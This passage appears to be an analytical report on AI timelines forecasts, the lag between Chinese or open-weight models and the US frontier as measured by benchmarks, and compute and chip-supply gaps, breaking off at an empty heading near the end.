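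Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that the current speed-up is 2× and expects the excess over 1 to double every five months. He guesses that the speed-up will reach 20× at Automated Coder, the group's name for the point when AI companies would rather lose their human software engineers than their AI tools. At that rate, the excess takes 21 months to grow from 1 to 19 (4.25 doublings). If it doubles every 3.6 months, roughly what the staff surveys imply, it takes 15 months. Evidence about the speed of research could therefore move this forecast by half a year, considerably more than a moderate revision to algorithmic progress would.

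Cheaper inference could also add to the speed-up. If the cost of running an AI researcher falls tenfold, the same chips can run ten times as many. But these researchers would still compete for chips to run experiments. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 analysis for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could also hold back progress.

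### The threshold for self-reinforcing growth

Whether automated research would accelerate without more hardware depends on the returns to software research. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*, the returns are *r*. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the amount they do each month is proportional to the efficiency of their software:

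- If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total research makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. The next doubling requires twice as much research but proceeds 2.3 times as fast, so it takes 13% less time. Every later doubling is quicker than the one before.
- If *r* is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7 times with each doubling. The next one takes 15% longer, and progress gradually slows.

According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of 1, so researchers can't say whether automated research would lead to explosive progress or taper off.

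A single cost drop could raise the estimate of *r*, but it barely changes the probability that *r* exceeds 1, because the uncertainty in *r* is much greater than the likely increase. Researchers derive *r* by dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of growth in research. Raising algorithmic progress from 4× to 5× a year, with the same research effort, therefore raises *r* by 16%. That would move an estimate of 0.9 to 1.04, just over the threshold, so a modest surprise could have large consequences if *r* were known precisely.

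Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI describes two larger corrections that work in opposite directions. Several estimates of *r* assume that efficiency has improved 3× a year. Ho's best guess is 10×, which would roughly double those estimates under the same formula. But part of the measured progress probably came from training at larger scale, not from research. A developer who automated its research but couldn't expand its training runs would lose that part, so *r* would be lower than it looks. Simply multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress would also be wrong, because slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

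Ho came to consider a software-driven explosion less likely, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automating AI research would raise efficiency by five orders of magnitude in a year. Better data might avoid the limit, for instance if AI systems could build better tasks for reinforcement learning without larger training runs. However, the *AI 2027* forecasters recently began accounting for the time a developer needs to train a new model before benefiting from better algorithms. This made a very fast takeoff less likely in their forecasting model.

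### How forecasters responded

Few forecasters recorded a change they attributed to a cheap model. The best-documented forecasts come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, three months after R1. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to it, shows that three of the scenario's authors moved their median dates for superhuman AI programmers later during 2025. Their first forecasts in this series already reflected whatever they had learned from DeepSeek, so the series can't show how they first reacted.

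Two of them then moved sharply the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They gave several reasons:

- METR's measure of task length was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5.
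- Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered the task length required for Automated Coder from three years to one.
- Coding agents had become much more useful and popular. Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

None of these is about the cost of reaching an old capability. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* again shortened the group's forecasts slightly, after DeepSeek's V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out. It relied on coding speed-ups and company revenue, and used Chinese models mainly to check an earlier prediction about how far behind they would be.

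Other records can't isolate the effect of a cost drop. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). It first asked them about timelines in summer 2025, months after R1, so it has no earlier forecasts to compare. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first time it repeated the question. An earlier round, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked about AI speeding up its own development, which is the more relevant mechanism for timelines. The forecasting platform Metaculus does not appear to have published any analysis linking a change in its users' timelines to R1 or Kimi K3.

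In early 2025, people did come to expect advanced AI sooner, but the podcast host Wiblin (2026) attributes this to OpenAI's o1 and o3 and says the shift fully reversed in the second half of the year. R1 came out between o1 and o3, so even with a precise record of opinion from those months, it would be hard to separate the effect of cheaper reasoning models from the effect of reasoning models in general.

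The clearest recorded surprise about Kimi K3 was how close it came to the best American models. According to Gordon, many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese developer to get that close for another six months. This is a reason to revise estimates of how quickly followers catch up, but it is weak evidence about when the leaders will reach the next milestone.

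## How quickly do others reach what the frontier has reached?

On broad tests, the best Chinese and open-weight models of 2026 performed about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier. In July 2026, estimates of how far behind Kimi K3 was ranged from six weeks to six months, depending on which benchmarks analysts used and how they compared the scores.

### Two directions, two methods

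The backward-looking lag is a measurement of how long ago the frontier reached a follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current level. The two are equal only if the frontier and the follower improve at the same speed.

Suppose the frontier is 6 points ahead of a follower on some scale and gains 18 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The frontier was at the follower's level four months ago, but the follower will need six months to reach the frontier's current level. By then the frontier will have gained another 9 points. Most headlines give the backward-looking lag, which is four months here. When the frontier is improving faster, that lag makes the follower look closer than it is.

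Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts can match a follower to the frontier models that score just above and just below it. In data from Epoch AI, a reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, released on 25 July 2025, scores 145.3 on the ECI. That is between the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 25 March, and OpenAI's o3, from 16 April, so it lagged the frontier by 3.3 to 4 months.

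The other way is to fit one trend line to the leaders and another to the followers, then measure the time between the lines. This makes the result less sensitive to the release dates of individual models, but it can hide a real change of pace. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers trend lines but reports both measures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Errors in the scores affect both methods. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 144.6, which implies a lag of about eight months. But the interval around that score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The frontier passed 141.0 with o1, a year before V3.2, and 147.2 with xAI's Grok 4, less than five months before V3.2.

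### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Each benchmark gets two numbers. Its difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise with capability:

*expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))*

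The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, and nobody has to set each benchmark's weight by hand.

An invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 shows why analysts need such a scale:

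| Capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 145 | 27% |
| 155 | 73% |
| 165 | 95% |
| 175 | 99% |

A ten-point difference in capability changes the raw score by 46 percentage points in the middle of the range but by only 4 at the top. The gap in raw scores can therefore shrink simply because the leaders have few questions left to get right.

Some widely reported figures for the gap between Chinese and American models cannot be converted into months without knowing how close the tests were to their ceiling. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% by October.

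CAISI, the American testing body, uses a simpler version of the same theory. It estimates the difficulty of each task and assumes that the chance of success rises equally sharply with capability on every task. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

### What the measurements show

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI first estimated a lag of about three months and later about four.

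In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI gave V4 a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. The table shows six of the nine benchmarks used to calculate those scores.

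| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
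| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

The obvious criticism is that nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. CAISI wrote the tasks and had not published a detailed description of them when it released the results. It is also not neutral, since its duties include comparing American models with those of "adversaries". When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

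On the other hand, developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running V4 correctly. The largest gap was on a public test, a set of hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks.

The choice of subjects is a more serious problem for the eight-month estimate. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 was close to the leaders in science and level with them in mathematics, where all the models scored near the maximum. The eight-month lag is an average across these subjects, so few users would experience it.

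The next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. Results again varied by test. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

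In hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on 70 of the institute's own short tasks, GLM-5.2 also performed like Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before V4 Pro. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months.

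UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in this field had narrowed. But it compared these models only with closed ones released up to February 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded, and it warned that its results could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would make similar jumps.

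### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks, and they made it look like a frontier model. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work. None tested hacking, biology or very long inputs, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics.

K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5, which Anthropic launched 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, was the first model to pass K3's level on that index. Opus 4.8, the model just below K3, was 49 days older than K3. K3 therefore lagged the frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months.

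That estimate depends heavily on release dates. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 until August, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been the first stronger model, and K3 could have been as little as a week behind.

K3 has a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), which scaling01 calculated from Epoch AI's first results for the model and some of Moonshot's own. That is just above the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, and below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, from March.

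| Comparison for Kimi K3 | Lag in months | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 | – |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest models | 5.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 | – |
| Forward to Mythos Preview's ECI, at Moonshot's pace | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview's ECI, at the pace of the best Chinese models | 11 | 8.7 to 14.4 |

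Most of the difference between the first four rows comes from the choice of benchmarks. Agentic work and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at both. It ranked first in a contest where people compare web pages built by different models, so it had no lag on that skill. The ECI results also included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

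The two indices usually agree closely. For other models, a score like K3's on the Artificial Analysis index corresponds to an ECI of about 158.3, nearly three points above K3's preliminary ECI. A developer that concentrated on the skills most visible to customers would produce such a gap, but it is also within the normal error of the conversion.

The last two rows use a harder target, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Its ECI would be about 161, by scaling01's estimate, which converts a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Moonshot's models have gained 13.8 points a year, and at that pace one of them would reach 161 on 23 December. That is 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's announcement and a little over five months after K3's.

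The forward-looking lag is longer because the frontier had jumped. American developers went from K3's level to Mythos Preview's in about two months, and Moonshot takes almost five months to improve that much at its usual pace. Fitting a line to the best models from all Chinese developers gives a later date, 7 March 2027, because that line rises more slowly than the line for Moonshot alone.

American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 is far behind the leading American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never ran its own code on the target,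 the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The two institutes did not give K3's lag in months, and its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists no broader CAISI evaluation of K3. Four to six months is therefore the best available estimate of K3's general lag, but it rests on a preliminary score that one analyst calculated. A company that only wants a model to build websites could reasonably ignore this estimate and use the ranking for that task.

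### Why gaps open and close

Interconnects shortened its estimate of the gap to 3–5 months in response to K3, but the gap may not keep narrowing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) argues that it widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to train models and jumps ahead. Other developers work out what it did, copy the method and catch up, until someone finds the next one.

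One study divides the history of language models into three eras and tests the leading models of each with benchmarks from that time. It then measures how long open-weight models took to match each era's first important closed model.

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
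| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The time taken roughly halves with each era. Cloutier and colleagues call this trend remarkably consistent, but it rests on only three points, and the last depends on a judgement about where the era began. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the third era started with GPT-5.2, the time would fall from 8.5 months to six, a drop of much less than half.

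The measure also counts the lag only until a follower matches the first model of an era, while the leaders keep improving. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in June 2026, a week after Anthropic launched Fable 5. And high benchmark scores don't always make a model as useful as the leading ones. K3 scored above Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose for the third era, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

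The idea of a cycle is more convincing than the halving. It explains how the Chinese lag could range from four to 14 months within three years, and why UK AISI was reluctant to extrapolate from models released before the jumps of April 2026. It also gives forecasters reason to distrust a short lag late in a cycle. By then followers have had time to copy the current method, so the gap is smallest just before the next method widens it again.

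### Measurements since the summer

The best test of a forward-looking lag so far concerns hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Of the models Z.ai tested, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic confirmed in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this.

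The two models are just over four months apart, half of the 8.6 months forecast for others to match Mythos Preview's general level. The comparison covers only one skill, and GLM-5.3 may not be as good at it as Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial reason to draw attention to a rival's weak safeguards, but Z.ai, whose interests are different, described the model's abilities similarly. A follower can evidently acquire a specific dangerous skill well before it matches the frontier overall.

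Estimates of the general gap still vary. Chinese open-weight models are four months behind, according to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. The two figures are compatible because the second describes a possible future gap.

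All these lags describe followers who can learn from the leaders. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that Chinese capabilities come partly from domestic chips, talent and data, and partly from American chips and models. A four-month lag therefore doesn't mean that Chinese developers would catch up four months after American developers stopped.

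### Four ways for a capability to spread

When people say a capability has spread, they may mean that another large developer has trained an equally capable model, that anyone can download one, that one runs on an ordinary computer, or that organisations use one in their work. These can happen years apart, and a drop in cost affects each differently.

| Kind of spread | Evidence on the lag | What speeds it up |
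|---|---|---|
| Another large developer trains an equal | 4 to 8 months on broad tests | Cheaper training |
| Anyone can download the weights | About the same at present | A developer's decision to publish |
| The model runs on a personal computer | Roughly 8 months or more | Smaller models |
| Organisations use it | Nobody has measured it in months | Lower prices, and time |

Cheaper training most directly affects other large developers. This access effect is the kind of spread that R1 and K3 demonstrated. It doesn't open the field to everyone, because developers must also pay for experiments to stay competitive.

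Open-weight models and Chinese models currently lag the frontier by similar amounts because the leading Chinese developers publish most of their best models, though they could stop. Alibaba used to keep its largest models on its own cloud service, but just after K3's release it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, according to Interconnects. The same week, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. Neither decision resulted from a fall in costs. Cheaper training affects openness only indirectly, by letting more developers build a model of a given standard, which makes it more likely that one of them will publish its weights.

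Whether a model runs on a personal computer depends mostly on memory. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common level of compression, K3's 2.78 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes. The best gaming graphics cards have 32 gigabytes, so K3 would fill more than 40 of them. DeepSeek's V3 would need about 336 gigabytes.

The mixture-of-experts design that made these models cheap to train worsens this problem, because a computer has to store even the parameters it isn't using. A drop in training cost from this design does almost nothing for someone with a gaming computer, but a drop from better data or distillation can help a lot, because those methods let a smaller model do the same work.

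OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b gives a rough idea of the lag. It came out in August 2025 with an ECI of 139.6 in Epoch AI's data, a level the frontier had passed eight months earlier with o1. The score is uncertain by about four points either way. At half a byte per parameter, the model needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for a gaming card but not for some expensive desktop computers. Models small enough for a gaming card would probably be further behind.

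Narrow skills reach home users sooner than broad knowledge does. On the day it released R1, DeepSeek also released a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from it. The smaller model kept most of R1's ability in competition mathematics and needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a good gaming card. A home user could therefore have strong mathematical reasoning four months after OpenAI first demonstrated it, but without the breadth of knowledge that OpenAI's model also had.

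### From download to daily use

People don't always adopt the most capable model available. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025. In the month after its release, it had only a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had over the same period, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one download can serve a million customers or sit unused on a researcher's disk. CAISI reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, yet Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Their claim is exaggerated, but it fits the view that open-weight models became useful for real jobs only when they could work as agents.

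By August 2026, open models were clearly in use. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues report that this was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March, although the two figures are almost five months apart and a token from a cheap model usually brings in much less revenue.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, mainly because of their cost, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance. It also found that much of this use was hard to track, which is one reason nobody can reliably estimate how far it lags behind the frontier.

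The cost that matters to these users is the price of running a model. In UK AISI's tests of long network attacks, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Differences this large can change what an organisation can afford to automate, provided the cheaper model succeeds often enough.

But price is only one obstacle. Interconnects expects open-weight models to bring the most benefit when businesses adapt them into specialised agents for their own fields, and expects this to take much longer than the spread of ready-made products from the leading companies. A business has to collect its own data, test the agent and change how its staff work, and a cheaper model does little to shorten any of those steps.

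## Does a lead last when catching up gets cheaper?

A developer can lead by reaching a capability first, by staying a constant distance ahead of its rivals, or by earning profits that rivals can't compete away. Cheaper catch-up affects each kind of lead differently. American developers still reach most new capabilities first, and their lead over Chinese developers on broad tests has stayed roughly constant, but each new capability seems to stay exclusive for less time. Whether they can earn lasting profits from such short periods is much less certain.

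### How the largest spender stays ahead

Pilz and colleagues divide developers into large investors who push the frontier forward, secondary actors who spend heavily without trying to advance it, and individuals or academics with little compute. A developer gains a new ability, which they call Capability X, when its model passes a performance threshold. As efficiency rises, every developer's performance improves, and the largest investor crosses the threshold first, followed by the others in order of budget. By the time the others cross it, the leader has gained newer abilities that they lack.

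In the example below, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and Capability X requires a score of 95.

| Developer | Budget | Starting score | Reaches 95 if efficiency rises 4× a year | Reaches 95 if it rises 10× a year | Leader's score by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $1 billion | 90 | 10 months | 6 months | 95 |
| Small company | $10 million | 70 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 115 |
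| University group | $100,000 | 50 | 7.5 years | 4.5 years | 135 |

The time for which the large company has Capability X to itself follows from a short formula:

*lead in years = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)*

The larger company leads the small one by 3.3 years if costs fall 4× a year and by two years if they fall 10× a year. Faster-falling costs therefore let the small company reach the larger one's current level sooner, but the larger company always stays 20 points ahead.

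The model's assumptions, such as constant budgets and equal access to better methods, don't hold in practice. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies. Leaders also keep their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Concentrated investment and secrecy widen the gap between leaders and followers, while the release of open weights narrows it.

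The leader's advantage also disappears when extra performance stops being useful. An application that only has to recognise a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from a model that understands rarer words. Extra performance may not help defend against misuse either. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. A short lead is more useful in cybersecurity, because the leader can find and fix flaws before followers can exploit them.

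In direct contests, such as trading or lawsuits, the side with a slightly better model can win most of the rewards. A company can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for instance by building its model into software they already use.

### Can a developer keep up with a tenth of the compute?

Anson Ho examined this question for Epoch AI in April 2026. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A new method that makes everyone equally efficient would leave a tenfold spending gap unchanged, so Ho looked for savings that help poorer developers more.

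Developers with few chips could try to catch up by inventing better methods faster. They have a strong reason to economise, and they can take risks that would be too expensive in a much larger training run. DeepSeek, for example, has produced several important efficiency techniques. But testing ideas takes compute, and some methods help more at larger scale. Richer companies also pay more, with junior research scientists earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Ho concludes that richer companies probably have the advantage here, but accepts that those inventions may not have required much compute.

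Followers can also reproduce what the leaders have done. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Leaders can also copy followers, and the methods of open-weight developers are the easiest to copy.

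The remaining way for followers to catch up is to use the leaders' models, mainly through distillation. Ho considers this the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up, because it could reduce the compute they need severalfold while doing little for the leaders.

Ho judges that these routes narrow a tenfold gap without closing it, though another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. One weakness of this view is that separate savings multiply. If distillation saved a factor of three and copied methods another factor of two, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 1.7. Ho doesn't estimate the saving from copying, so the conclusion depends on judging that the combined saving stays below a factor of ten.

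### Kimi K3 as a test

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 three months later. Ho's argument implies that such a model should come close to the frontier without reaching it. On the broadest measure K3 did, trailing the frontier by roughly four to six months.

The gap can also be expressed in compute. K3's preliminary score on the ECI was 155.5, while scaling01 gives 160 for Claude Fable 5. If doubling the training compute adds about 2.6 points, Fable had 3.3 times K3's effective compute. If Anthropic used ten times as much training compute as Moonshot, then Moonshot made up about a factor of three by other means, which is close to what Ho expected. But nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio of their training compute, and given the uncertainty in the two scores, Fable's lead in effective compute could be anything from none to nearly twentyfold.

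K3's design also fits Ho's view that compute matters most. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's benchmarks, but remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor suggest that Opus 4.8 has only about 1.5 trillion parameters, according to scaling01. One of Moonshot's new methods, which changes how a model's layers use the results of earlier layers, matched the standard design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. But a developer would need about ten such 1.25× gains to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

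Others thought K3 had closed the gap. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". But K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, even though the index favours K3's strengths. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* a lag of at least four months and probably six, with pre-training further behind than post-training.

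Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, is a harder case for Ho. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the same firm's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. The scale had probably changed, since the older K3 had scored 57 in July. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning than it had for K3.

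Moonshot had therefore overtaken the best public models of two much richer companies on one popular measure, but not Anthropic's. The result may not have lasted. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 in early December, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, and doesn't explain why the score differs from October's. A single company's lead looks much less secure than the lead of the American companies as a group.

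### What could widen the gap

Trend lines give contradictory forecasts. In July, scaling01 extended the Artificial Analysis trends and found that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI they would never catch up. Differences between companies explain part of the ECI result. Anthropic's models were gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot, so the Chinese companies were falling behind Anthropic but keeping up with OpenAI. Chip supply is probably a better guide to the next few years than either trend.

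Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which of its chips would fill them. They estimated that the site's capacity was equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity.

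That share may fall. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued until early 2028, Horinger would have less than 3% of the largest centre's capacity.

Single sites are a poor measure of a country's total computing power, but the gap in chip production is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. They expect Nvidia to make about 6 million AI chips and Huawei 1.5 million, with Huawei's newest chip delivering about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. They also expect Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030, partly because export controls keep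 the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The gap in data centre capacity is smaller, with Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counting over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, about 2.3 times as much.

Chinese developers have partly avoided this shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for large amounts of such computing. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. According to the report, the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later,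 partly because American companies have better safeguards against distillation.

These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access. Still, longer intervals between releases would put a company further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose every new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out. With a release every six months, the company's best model is eight months behind on average, because the frontier keeps moving between releases. With a release every year, the average is 11 months.

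When developers withhold models from the public, the true gap is wider than it looks. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If Moonshot matches it in late December, as forecast, the lag is ten months counted from February, instead of 8.6 counted from the announcement. But the public doesn't know when Moonshot's own staff first use its models, so the dates aren't fully comparable. Withholding a model also stops followers from training on its outputs, though the developer gives up revenue.

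*Moonshot's Red Queen* says many people thought Mythos alone might give Anthropic a lasting advantage. It also quotes a leaked Anthropic investor presentation, which predicted that companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That prediction now looks too strong, given how quickly Z.ai's GLM-5.3 learned to build complete cyberattacks. Anthropic warned when it announced Mythos that such abilities would soon spread.

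The leaked prediction would be more plausible if AI did much of the research, because a leading company can run more copies of a better model to improve its next one. In April 2026, Ho considered this effect noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years. Suppose efficiency normally improves 4× a year, and AI makes the leader's research twice as fast but the follower's only one and a half times as fast. The leader's efficiency then improves 16× a year and the follower's 8×, so the gap in effective compute doubles every year. Copying would offset some of this, and followers have capable research tools too. For example, K3 matched Fable 5 on a test of writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

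### What could narrow it

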